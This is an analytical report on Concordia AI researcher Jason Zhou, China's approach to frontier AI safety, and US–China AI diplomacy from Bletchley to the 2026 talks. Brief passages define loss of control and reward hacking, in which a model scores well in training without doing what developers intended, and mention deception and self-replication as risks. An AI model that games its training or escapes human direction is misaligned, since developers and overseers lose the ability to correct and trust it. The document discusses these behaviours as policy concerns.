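# Jason Zhou on China's part in international AI safety diplomacy and the US–China dialogue

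## Jason Zhou, Concordia AI and how he studies China

Jason Zhou researches Chinese AI policy at Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance. Readers outside China know him mainly for two 2024 texts he wrote with colleagues. One is a long report on what China does about the gravest risks of advanced AI. The other is a magazine article arguing that China is willing and able to help reduce those risks, and that the West should work with it. The risks include people using AI models to build biological weapons or mount cyberattacks, and *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts in ways people can no longer direct or stop.

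Most people with a stake in whether Zhou is right cannot easily check, because the documents are in Chinese and many of the relevant meetings are closed. Foreign officials and companies rely on a small number of intermediaries, including Concordia AI, which has briefed the Brookings Institution and Google DeepMind, among others, on its findings. This section therefore explains how Zhou and his colleagues work and who pays them, before the report turns to their conclusions.

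DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, lists Zhou as a senior research manager for international AI governance, responsible for promoting international cooperation on AI safety. Before that, he was a business advisory manager in the Beijing office of the US-China Business Council, an association of American companies that do business in China. There he researched China's information technology industry and Chinese policy on data security, cybersecurity and privacy. He earned a master's degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing as a Schwarzman Scholar and wrote his thesis on China–US relations.

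### What Zhou has signed

Zhou's name is on only some of Concordia AI's many publications. In August 2023 a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, released a scholars' draft of a national AI law. Zhou and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng edited the English version, DigiChina's *Translation* (2023). He was also the sole author of one of the five comments on the draft in Webster and Zhou's *Forum* (2023). The draft's main tool was a "negative list" of AI activities that would need a government permit, and Zhou noted that the drafters had not explained how the list would be drawn up. He saw the draft's clauses on human control and large general-purpose models as further evidence of some convergence between Chinese and foreign experts, but left open whether anyone would put such safeguards into practice.

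Zhou and Ng wrote both 2024 texts with Brian Tse, who founded and runs Concordia AI. They published the article, *To Prevent an AI Apocalypse, the World Needs to Work With China*, in The Diplomat in February, and the report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, on 14 May. The report is a deck of 107 slides that updated a first edition from the previous autumn.

Authorship of the other editions is less clear. Concordia AI released the first on 23 October 2023, according to its newsletter *AI Safety in China #4*. A forum post that reproduces the executive summary, *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), credits "Concordia Consulting" and no individuals. But Zhou, Ng and Tse call it "our report" in The Diplomat, so he presumably contributed to it. The list of editions up to 2025 that accompanies The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with Tse, *Chinese AI*, doesn't name authors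 either. Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad announced the 2026 edition in Concordia AI's newsletter on 14 July. They also sign the newsletter's regular briefs of autumn 2026, and Zhou's name is not on any of the posts it lists from May to October of that year.

Other people also speak for Concordia. Tse alone signed the Time op-ed *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* When a Concordia delegation briefed OpenAI staff in San Francisco in October 2026, Tse and Ng described the talks, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*. Zhou's easily traceable signed work stops in May 2024. He may well share Concordia's later views, but they don't appear under his name.

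### Documents and databases

Zhou starts by reading Chinese official documents in the original, and some of his findings are about what they leave out. Zhou, Ng and Tse read the 2024 Government Work Report, the premier's yearly statement of priorities, and found a new programme for applying AI across the economy but no mention of large models or artificial general intelligence. In the public material on the premier's visit to a Beijing AI laboratory that spring, they found one brief reference to safety, on a presentation slide.

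Zhou argued in the *Forum* that China will probably change both its rules and how it implements them as its concerns shift, so analysts need to know which risks influential Chinese people worry about, as well as studying its statutes. The reports therefore cover experts' speeches, company practice and opinion polls in addition to regulation. The polls turned out to be nearly useless. In the one new survey in the Spring 2024 report, over two-thirds of respondents were under 35.

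Concordia AI also maintains databases of governance documents, technical safety papers and unofficial dialogues between China and the West. The papers database includes work with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors, but only on large models or AI for scientific research, which leaves out many safety papers about smaller systems. Zhou, Ng and Tse counted nearly 15 such papers a month over the six months before publication, up from 6 a month over the previous seven months. They classed 11 research groups as "key" because each had at least one member among the last two or three names, usually the senior ones, on at least three such papers. By December 2024 the number of key groups had reached 24, according to Concordia AI's annual review, *AI Safety in China* (2025), although monthly output had held steady through the year.

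The number of Chinese safety papers did rise, but that doesn't show whether safety was becoming a larger share of Chinese AI research. Answering that would require a count of all Chinese papers on large models over the same months, a field that was growing quickly for its own reasons. On quality, the three report that eight of the eleven groups had a senior safety researcher with a best-paper award or nomination, or a place in a citation-based ranking of top scientists. They call these measures incomplete and lagging, which seems right, since a prize for earlier work on computer vision, for example, would be weak evidence of the quality of someone's safety research.

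### Three tracks of diplomacy

The dialogues database uses diplomatic terms that recur throughout this subject. *Track 1* means official talks between governments, such as the first US–China government meeting on AI. That meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the day the Spring report came out.

*Track 2* means unofficial talks between experts who do not represent their governments. The host of Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) describes the participants as former officials and experts without a government affiliation. Brookings has long run such a dialogue with Tsinghua University on AI and national security. According to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), it is valuable partly because it lets the two sides explore a problem before their governments have settled positions on it.

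*Track 1.5* talks are also unofficial, but some government officials take part, according to a brief on such dialogues by IAPS, an AI policy think tank. On 25 August 2026, people from Chinese government agencies and think tanks met in Beijing with an American group that included the Asia Society. AI was on the agenda, as MLex reported in *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

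The line between the tracks is probably less clear on the Chinese side. Some of China's most active policy experts work for bodies that answer to a ministry. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank whose reports Concordia AI follows closely, is one such body, and some of its former leaders have become government officials. An expert from such a body can attend a Track 2 meeting in a private capacity and still be a good guide to what officials think, or be less free than an American counterpart to depart from official views.

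### What counts as frontier AI

Zhou, Ng and Tse limit their report to *frontier AI*, the same scope as the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit. It covers the most capable general-purpose models, and also narrow models with dangerous capabilities, such as those for bioengineering. For 2024, they count GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as frontier models. They exclude GPT-3 as too weak, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as narrow and low in risk. The general-purpose examples are now out of date, because any model that counted as frontier in spring 2024 is far behind the ones that worry people today.

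They also leave out lethal autonomous weapons to concentrate on non-military risks. This is a defensible way to keep a report manageable, but it omits military AI, where the two governments have the most reason to distrust each other. When the three write that the major powers' views on AI safety are growing closer, they are describing civilian AI, and a reader who applies the claim to the whole relationship will be too hopeful.

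### One Chinese word, two English ones

The Chinese term for the field is 人工智能安全, "artificial intelligence *anquan*", and *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Zhou, Ng and Tse define AI *safety* as protection against broad harm from AI systems, through accident or misuse, while AI *security* is the protection of those systems from attack and tampering. Their report is about safety, so it excludes topics such as guarding a model's data or the buildings where developers train it. It includes topics that belong under either heading, such as the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks.

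The Chinese word 安全 can be translated as either "safety" or "security", and the choice affects what Western readers expect from a document. They may expect a "safety standard" for generative AI to test whether a model deceives its developers or could help somebody make a weapon, and a "security standard" to set rules about data and hackers. In February 2024, a Chinese cybersecurity standards committee known as TC260 finalised a standard on the 安全 of generative AI. Most of it concerns the content that goes into a model and comes out of it. Developers must, for instance, check at least 4,000 samples of their training data and find 96% of them compliant. The standard mentions deception, self-replication and biological weapons as long-term risks but sets no concrete measures against them, so somebody who knew only the English title "safety standard" would badly overestimate it.

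A more important case came that July, when the Communist Party's Central Committee called for oversight systems to ensure the 安全 of AI. The official English translation uses "safety", where translations of some earlier documents used "security", and Concordia AI drew attention to the change. The change is evidence, though perhaps more of how Beijing wanted foreigners to read the sentence than of what the sentence commits anyone to. The same meeting grouped the issue with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters, which is consistent with either translation.

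Where the meaning is unclear, Zhou and his co-authors write "safety/security". The newsletter ChinAI does the same in its translation of a CAICT study, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The double form is clumsy, but it leaves the question open for the reader. Concordia AI is careful but not always consistent. The Spring 2024 report discusses an industry body's "Safety and Security Governance Committee" (安全治理委员会), but near the end, where Concordia AI lists its own achievements, it claims a post on the same body's "AI Safety Governance Committee". The shorter name makes the committee sound closer to Concordia's own cause than it has been so far, since the committee's work has dealt mostly with content and data.

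### Concordia AI's interests

Concordia AI calls itself the only social enterprise in China that focuses on AI safety and governance. It advises on policy in China, helps build technical safety research there, and promotes international cooperation. In the Spring 2024 report, it stated that it has no affiliation with any government or political group and takes no money from one. It also disclosed consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It called these fees a potential conflict of interest but said none were related to the report. It did not name the companies or give amounts, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the AI developers in the report were clients.

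The committee post matters at least as much as the fees. Concordia AI was deputy chief expert of the committee, which belongs to the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China, and four central government departments oversee the alliance. Independence from government therefore means something narrower for Concordia than it would for a think tank in Washington. In its report, Concordia also describes the committee as the most active part of the alliance on frontier safety. That may be true, but Concordia holds a position on the committee and mentions this about thirty slides later.

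Since then, Concordia AI has grown closer to the developers it writes about. In 2025 it worked on a risk framework with Shanghai AI Lab, which AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes as a key state-backed laboratory. In November 2026 it published another, Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), with the model developer Z.AI. Zhou is not a contributor to it. The Spring 2024 report had faulted both Shanghai AI Lab and Z.AI, then called Zhipu AI, for disclosing no tests for the more dangerous capabilities.

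This access is valuable because companies' internal practice in China is, as Zhou, Ng and Tse put it, largely a black box. An organisation that sits on committees and organises conference forums will hear things that no document contains, such as which of several expert drafts officials have discussed. But people who need to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. Promoting cooperation is also Zhou's job, and a finding that China had no interest in safety would leave Concordia AI with little international work.

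If this slanted the facts, the report would probably be rosier. The three write that China had issued no new binding rules on frontier AI in six months, that its top leaders did not appear to focus on the subject, and that its industry associations worked mostly on content and data. They have also made their databases available, so others can check the counts. Any slant is more likely to be in which evidence they include and how generously they interpret it. In its review of 2024, Concordia AI says that its section on expert opinion concentrates on experts who had voiced concern about frontier risks. That is a reasonable way to find potential partners, but it shows little about what Chinese experts think on the whole. Another example is a claim by an executive at Ant Group, the payments company, that nearly 20% of its large-model technical staff worked on ethics. Zhou, Ng and Tse warn that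 nobody can verify the figure, but then suggest it may indicate that Chinese companies have an incentive to improve their safety practices. It may equally indicate that the companies have an incentive to say they are improving them.

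## Zhou's case for working with China, and the case against it

In February 2024, Zhou, Ng and Tse argued in The Diplomat against people who saw AI as a contest that only one country could win. They quoted Mark Esper, a former US defence secretary, who called the race with China "existential". They also cited a former Pentagon chief software officer, who believed China wanted to "dominate the future of the world" through AI.

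Their own argument is that misuse and loss of control threaten every country, and that countries can only deal with these dangers together. They think China has to take part because it is a leading AI power, and that it would be a useful partner because it has "the desire, foundation, and expertise" to help. In the second half of 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that their governments would talk about AI, and the UN set up an advisory body of 38 experts, two of them Chinese. The three called this a "critical window of opportunity" and warned of severe risks to humanity if countries failed to use it.

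The article doesn't adequately show that a shared danger calls for a joint response. Somebody could accept that a rogue model would threaten everyone and still think the best protection is for one careful country to stay far ahead. But the United States cannot make Chinese models safe on its own, and this reason for cooperating has become stronger since 2024. Almost all of China's models are open source, as *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out. Anyone can download such a model and change it without the developer's knowledge, so a careless decision in Beijing or Hangzhou can cause problems in any country.

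The evidence Zhou, Ng and Tse present divides fairly easily into "desire", "foundation" and "expertise", though they don't sort it that way themselves. The evidence of desire is China's diplomacy, including the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles that Xi introduced in October 2023. The evidence of foundation is China's rules on generative AI, which require companies to go through a security review and register their products. Companies had registered at least 117 products by spring 2024, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*. The evidence of expertise is the technical papers on safety and the Chinese scientists who had joined Western colleagues in warning about extreme risks. Foundation and expertise are easier to establish than desire, because outsiders can read the rules and the papers, while a government can have many motives for signing a declaration.

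### Four proposals

The article's first and most ambitious proposal is that governments use the summits of 2024 and the new US–China talks to agree on joint measures against frontier risks. Most of this proposal consists of questions about which safety standards should be international and which each country can set for itself, how to govern frontier models that developers release openly, and whether developers could agree on the circumstances in which they would slow down or even pause. Leaving these questions open is reasonable in a short article, but it means the article proposes a subject for negotiation without taking a position on it.

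Their second proposal is that countries compare their domestic rules, such as licensing, outside audits and *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Two US senators had proposed a national oversight body, licences and incident reports for AI, and a Chinese expert draft of a national AI law had similar provisions. Some policy thinkers in the two countries had therefore proposed similar tools, which is a good reason for them to talk. But neither text was law, so the similarity is weak evidence of what either government would adopt.

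The third is joint research on technical safety, with labs or governments committing at least a third of their AI research funding to safety and governance. Twenty-four prominent academics supported that figure, as did the Chinese and Western scientists at a recent dialogue. *The State of AI Safety in China* reports that Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the developer 01.AI, and two other leading figures in Chinese AI also liked the idea of a minimum, but suggested between 10% and 20% of companies' staff or funding.

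Finally, they want AI powers to share the technology's benefits with developing countries, for instance by working with local communities so that new models can handle their languages. They expect China to be particularly good at this because it presents itself as a champion of such countries. Their safety argument is that the spread of frontier models is dangerous and nobody can manage it without those countries. Still, this proposal would require the least of Beijing of the four.

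By May the same authors had softened the list. The slide that restates it in the Spring report omits the pause and the question of open models, and replaces the one-third target with "greater international funding".

### Whose desire?

The rest of the Spring report is also more guarded. *The State of AI Safety in China* concluded that top leaders had not publicly made AI safety a higher priority. They were promoting faster development and stronger safety/security at the same time. Science minister Yin Hejun wrote an essay supporting AI ethics and international cooperation, but it also called for governing AI on the principle that "development is the greatest security". Regulators had already relaxed their draft rules on generative AI in 2023 after hearing from industry.

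The developers were no further along. DeepSeek described alignment with human values as its ultimate objective, but its technical paper on DeepSeek-V2 did not discuss testing against any safety benchmark. Zhipu AI's definition of safety covered harmful, toxic and controversial content. Shanghai AI Lab claimed to have a new way to reduce *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted, but did not explain how it measured success.

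Chinese leaders did sometimes talk about the gravest risks. Premier Li Qiang discussed "red lines" for AI at Davos in January 2024, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi spoke that spring of the need for human control. But Li was answering a question at an international forum, and Wang's job is to address foreign audiences. The Government Work Report, meant for officials at home, covered only AI's applications. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that Beijing at that point discussed frontier safety mostly with foreigners.

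Scientists and policy advisers were the ones who plainly wanted to work on catastrophic risk. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had briefed Xi on AI in 2018, warned in two party-run newspapers that artificial general intelligence could lead to human extinction. Concern varied even among advisers. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, later reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had acknowledged the risk of losing control of such systems but gave it medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

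So "China has the desire" was an overstatement in 2024. The findings support only the narrower claim that a group of well-placed Chinese experts wanted to cooperate and that their government was willing to let them. That may be enough for comparing rules and doing joint research, which academics can start without much enthusiasm from the Politburo, but not for joint measures, which require governments to take part.

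### The case against

If whoever is first to build the most powerful AI gains a lasting advantage, helping a rival is a mistake even when the help is meant to make its systems safer. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, co-founders of Gladstone AI, go further. In an interview for The Trajectory's *What Makes US-China Alignment Around AGI So Hard*, they argue that trusting China is dangerous, point to espionage in Western labs, and suggest that slowing China down may be vital for aligning AI safely. On this view a lead improves safety, presumably because a country that is well ahead can take its time. The argument is serious, but it depends on the leader actually slowing down and on its lead being large enough to let it do so.

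Other critics doubt Beijing's motives. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote before a 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he still supports narrow talks, but combined with maximum pressure through US export controls, which restrict sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. He thinks only this pressure will change Beijing's calculations.

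An account from the American side of the Biden-era diplomacy gives this suspicion some support. According to a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, China first met the proposal for AI talks with "a cold shoulder", partly because it resented the export controls. In this account, it changed its mind after realising that the world was looking to the two powers for leadership and that it had little to lose by talking. These ordinary diplomatic motives would have been enough to bring China to the talks without any real concern about AI safety, though they don't rule out such concern.

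In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026), Wong and Fedasiuk see a commercial motive as well. Both are fellows at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank. They argue that model safety in China has so far mainly meant the security of the regime, and that Chinese engagement abroad may have been "more performative than substantive". That engagement can still benefit China. It offers developing countries data centres, training and cheap models, and those countries may adopt Chinese rules along with them. An American company would then have to build a separate model for each such market, stay out, or censor its answers. This argument makes Zhou, Ng and Tse's fourth proposal look quite different, since the same training programme can both meet a poor country's needs and help Huawei's sales. Wong and Fedasiuk still want Washington to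 take part in international AI bodies and compete for influence there.

In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for AI to remain under human control and also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* treats the second remark as a brazen attack on US technology restrictions, and China's wider campaign on AI governance as largely self-serving.

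Compliance would also be hard to check, because outsiders cannot easily see what a lab has trained or whether it has tested for a dangerous ability. The Harrises discuss tamper-proof chips as one way to verify an agreement, but without such a tool, China and the US would have to take each other's word. This is a strong objection to an agreed pause, because whoever cheated could gain a great deal. It is a much weaker objection to sharing a method for testing models, because the recipient can try the method out.

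### Tse's reply and Sheehan's middle view

Tse answered critics of this kind in an August 2025 op-ed in Time. He argued against a view he considers common in Washington and Silicon Valley, that the United States needn't care about AI safety because China doesn't. He wrote that Chinese leaders see safety as necessary for moving fast, and quoted Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's remark at Davos that a driver needs working brakes to accelerate with confidence.

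Tse's best evidence fills part of the gap that Zhou, Ng and Tse had found a year earlier. In April 2025 Xi chaired a Politburo study session on AI and warned of "unprecedented" risks, and China's National Emergency Response Plan now lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Both were addressed to Chinese officials. Tse's other numbers are weaker evidence. Regulators had removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market, which shows that they enforce their rules, but China's early AI rules were mainly about the content AI puts online, so the removals may not have reduced any catastrophic risk.

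Tse's conclusion is also more modest than the Diplomat article's. If he is right, American companies lose an excuse for recklessness, but it doesn't follow that Beijing would make a good partner.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, falls between the two camps. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), he found mounting evidence that Chinese scientists and officials shared Western worries about extreme risks. But he judged that China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States, and that this made binding agreements "a long shot". He saw more hope in narrow technical exchanges. During the Cold War, the United States shared technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union, because it was safer if both countries had the technology. Sheehan conceded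 that AI safety had no equivalent to share yet.

Two years later, in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) turned this into a policy he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer for its own security, whatever the other does, and the two would exchange warnings and testing methods where this helps. For example, a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. On verification, Sheehan doesn't think officials should take each other's word for anything, but he argues that they can learn from long technical conversations whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, which is useful to know even though it guarantees nothing.

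This is probably the most defensible version of Zhou's case. It keeps the exchange of rules and research, treats binding agreements as a bonus, and doesn't require anyone to establish what China wants.

### Where the sides part

One disagreement is over whether signing agreements changes China's conduct. Sheehan noted that the Bletchley Declaration placed no new requirements on signatories, and that China had another reason to sign, since its officials feared exclusion from international rule-making. Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and other Chinese companies also signed, but AI Frontiers later reported that none of them had fulfilled the commitments. Compliance was uneven worldwide, so this is weak evidence that Chinese companies in particular acted in bad faith. But safety practice within China is still limited. Only five of ten leading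 Chinese developers published safety test results with any release over the past year, according to Concordia AI figures in Thorbecke (2026), *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*.

The sides also disagree about whether the Chinese experts who meet Western colleagues have any influence in Beijing. Sheehan partly supports Zhou on this point. Academics have a stronger voice in Chinese policy than in American policy, where technology executives often dominate. In 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to remain always under human control, and two years later the same demand appeared in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. The experts may have persuaded the leadership, or the leadership may have adopted a phrase that required nothing of it. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Communist Party's goals for AI seriously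 constrain what individual scientists and companies can do. The experts can still be useful partners, but they may lose their influence when safety would slow China's development.

The last disagreement is about export controls on chips. Zhou, Ng and Tse do not mention them in The Diplomat, a large omission in an article about setting aside geopolitical differences. In Washington, supporters and critics of cooperation mostly agree that AI safety talks should stay separate from export controls. Sheehan would walk out of talks if Chinese officials only wanted to trade safety measures for looser controls, and MacCarthy and Schonander report that McGuire also wants export controls off the agenda.

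Beijing may not accept the separation. Thorbecke reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, takes a milder view in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She favours exchanges on testing and incident reports, but says China would not accept a passive role in frameworks defined by the United States alone. McGuire's maximum pressure would make that suspicion harder to dispel, though the Biden administration eventually got its talks while the export controls were still in place.

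## What official diplomacy has shown: Bletchley, the UN and the US–China talks

In November 2023, China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. They also agreed to identify and keep studying the risks they share, and to develop their own policies in response, which could differ from country to country. The declaration doesn't oblige any government to test a model, restrict one or report anything.

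China sent Wu Zhaohui, then a vice-minister of science and technology, to the Bletchley summit. He spoke in the opening session about keeping AI under human control and giving developing countries more of a voice. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Zhou, Ng and Tse concluded from the summit that dialogue on AI safety between China and the West "can yield meaningful results".

A sceptic would answer that China gave up nothing by signing and gained a place at the summit. China was also absent from the summit's more practical business on the second day, when a smaller group of governments agreed with leading companies on testing models before release. Its absence doesn't show that it would have refused, but it does mean that Bletchley is evidence only of China's willingness to agree to general principles.

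Later events are better evidence for Zhou, Ng and Tse's reading. China and France praised the declaration in a joint statement during Xi's state visit in May 2024, so Beijing was still endorsing the text six months later. China also offered to help prepare the next year's summit in Paris. The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a modest but useful common reference on the science of the risks. AI Safety in China reported that when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited the report to argue that managing the risks of general-purpose AI had become a global issue.

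### Two UN resolutions

The UN General Assembly unanimously adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024. The United States had introduced it, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. In July the Assembly adopted a second resolution, introduced by China and co-sponsored by the United States and over 140 other countries. Both resolutions are non-binding recommendations.

Most of what matters for frontier safety is in the sixth section of the March resolution, which covers testing and evaluation, ways for third parties to report misuse, risk management, tracing where content came from, and sharing information about risks. The first four sections deal with development and the digital divide between rich and poor countries, so even the American text on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI is largely about development. The July resolution is about *capacity building*, which means helping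 countries, mainly developing ones, gain the skills, data and infrastructure to use AI. It calls for more technology sharing, more multilingual training data and, on safety, safeguards against malicious use.

Zhou, Ng and Tse see the March resolution as the minimum that all countries agree on, and therefore as a basis for further cooperation. In a review of 2024 that does not carry Zhou's name, Concordia AI described the two resolutions together as "a baseline global common understanding". It also reported that China's UN ambassador had called them complementary and credited the United States with a "positive role".

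A text that every member state can accept probably won't contain anything that any of them would find hard to do. China did choose to co-sponsor the American resolution when it could have just let it pass. But each country introduced a resolution on the subject it cared about and then co-sponsored the other's. Diplomats often exchange such courtesies, and this one doesn't show that China had become keen on testing models, or the US on training data for smaller languages.

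China's later initiatives at the UN are a better guide to its priorities. In September 2024 Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced an action plan for capacity building. In December China set up a "Group of Friends" on the same subject but has published few details of the group's plans. Concordia AI's review lists no comparable Chinese UN initiative on testing.

### Geneva and the nuclear agreement

When Xi and Biden met at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in November 2023, they agreed to start government talks on AI. According to the American account, they "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems". The following April, Secretary of State Antony Blinken said during a trip to China that the talks would cover the risks of advanced AI and how to manage them. Zhou, Ng and Tse took such remarks as "hints" that frontier safety would be on the agenda. But every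 remark they listed about the content of the talks came from an American official. The Chinese side had said only that the dialogue would start soon.

The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Six months later, at the next APEC summit, Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its review of 2024, Concordia AI concluded that the dialogue had "achieved concrete results in one year". It also inferred that the Geneva meeting "may have discussed" catastrophic misuse and loss of control, because the director of the US AI Safety Institute took part.

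Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, is much less impressed. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the Geneva talks "failed to deliver meaningful progress". The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier US–China efforts in general turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or were derailed by unrelated disputes.

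These accounts of Geneva can be reconciled. If the Americans came to talk about extreme risks, somebody probably mentioned loss of control, as Concordia AI guessed. But raising the subject with diplomats who came to talk about chips is much less than working on it together. Singer's account is better evidence about the meeting, because he describes both delegations, while Concordia AI reasons from the presence of one American. His may well be the American version, though, and Chinese participants might explain their choice of delegates differently.

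The nuclear agreement is a stronger point in Concordia AI's favour, and Singer's article doesn't mention it. The United States had adopted the principle for itself in 2022, so the new part was China's consent. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the agreement a foundation for cooperation on nuclear risk and AI safety.

It is less clear that the Geneva dialogue contributed much to the agreement. Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter that the dialogue "produced" the agreement, but the delegations had met only once, and officials had other channels. The speaker who recalled the Biden-era diplomacy in ChinaTalk said Sullivan had discussed AI directly with Wang Yi.

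Under the agreement, each government could still let AI take a growing part in detecting attacks and advising commanders, as long as a human formally makes the decision. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He wants the two governments to build on the agreement with detailed methods for assessing and controlling the risks, and to bring in Britain, France and Russia.

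A further difficulty for Zhou's argument is that this agreement concerns military AI, so the one concrete success of the 2024 talks was outside the civilian field that Zhou, Ng and Tse had written about. The agreement is good news about nuclear weapons, but weak evidence that Beijing would accept joint rules on how companies test or release a model.

### Two years without talks

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. Chinese reluctance doesn't explain the gap well. After the nuclear agreement, Chinese officials said publicly that they wanted dialogue with the incoming US government. The same speaker in ChinaTalk, who had worked on the other side of American politics, said Trump's team dismissed AI safety entirely when it took office. In autumn 2025 Xi told Trump that their countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI, according to Concordia AI's newsletter,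 *AI Safety in China #23*. In early 2026, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos for official talks to resume, and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference.

Remarks like these are easy to make, and some came from people outside government. Still, Chinese officials and scholars repeatedly and publicly asked for talks, which is evidence against blaming Beijing for the silence.

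New models probably did more than Chinese persuasion to change minds in Washington. Singer writes that by May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was warning of large-scale attacks on American banks. Singer expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon. He also thought China had become a better partner for technical talks since Geneva. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the results as similar to his company's.

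### Has the new dialogue met?

After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI, but didn't say what it would cover. Bessent said the aim was to stop powerful models from reaching "non-state actors", such as terrorists. This is a difficult subject for China because most of its models are open. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke more broadly, saying the two sides should "check brakes before setting off".

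Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. On 20 September he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade negotiations. On AI, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports only that the two teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue between the two sides, evidently not counting the earlier talks in Geneva.

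Xi's state visit to Washington followed a few days later, and the two governments formally established the dialogue and agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts the next exchange "in November 2026". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) puts it "by November" and calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Otherwise the two texts match closely. Both describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, which falls well short of a commitment to reduce the risks.

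The incident channel may be more useful. Xiao Qian, who is also at Tsinghua, had warned in May that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A prompt message could prevent that if the recipient reads and believes it. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that, as late as 17 November, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

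Some people in China wanted the two governments to settle such questions quickly. In October, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"). It cited a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to make progress on specific problems in November. The article suggested that the governments first agree on a definition of "major risk", since they couldn't coordinate on much else without one. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what should happen if one government failed to do so. Agreeing on consequences for failing to report would be more demanding than anything the two governments have announced.

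Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen later that month would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides were going to share methods for testing advanced models.

The presidents met on 19 November, and the main AI result Bessent reported afterwards was again about weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. As Bessent described it, this goes well beyond the nuclear agreement of 2024. But Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports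 that neither side has explained how it would work. Until they do, it deserves less weight than the 2024 agreement.

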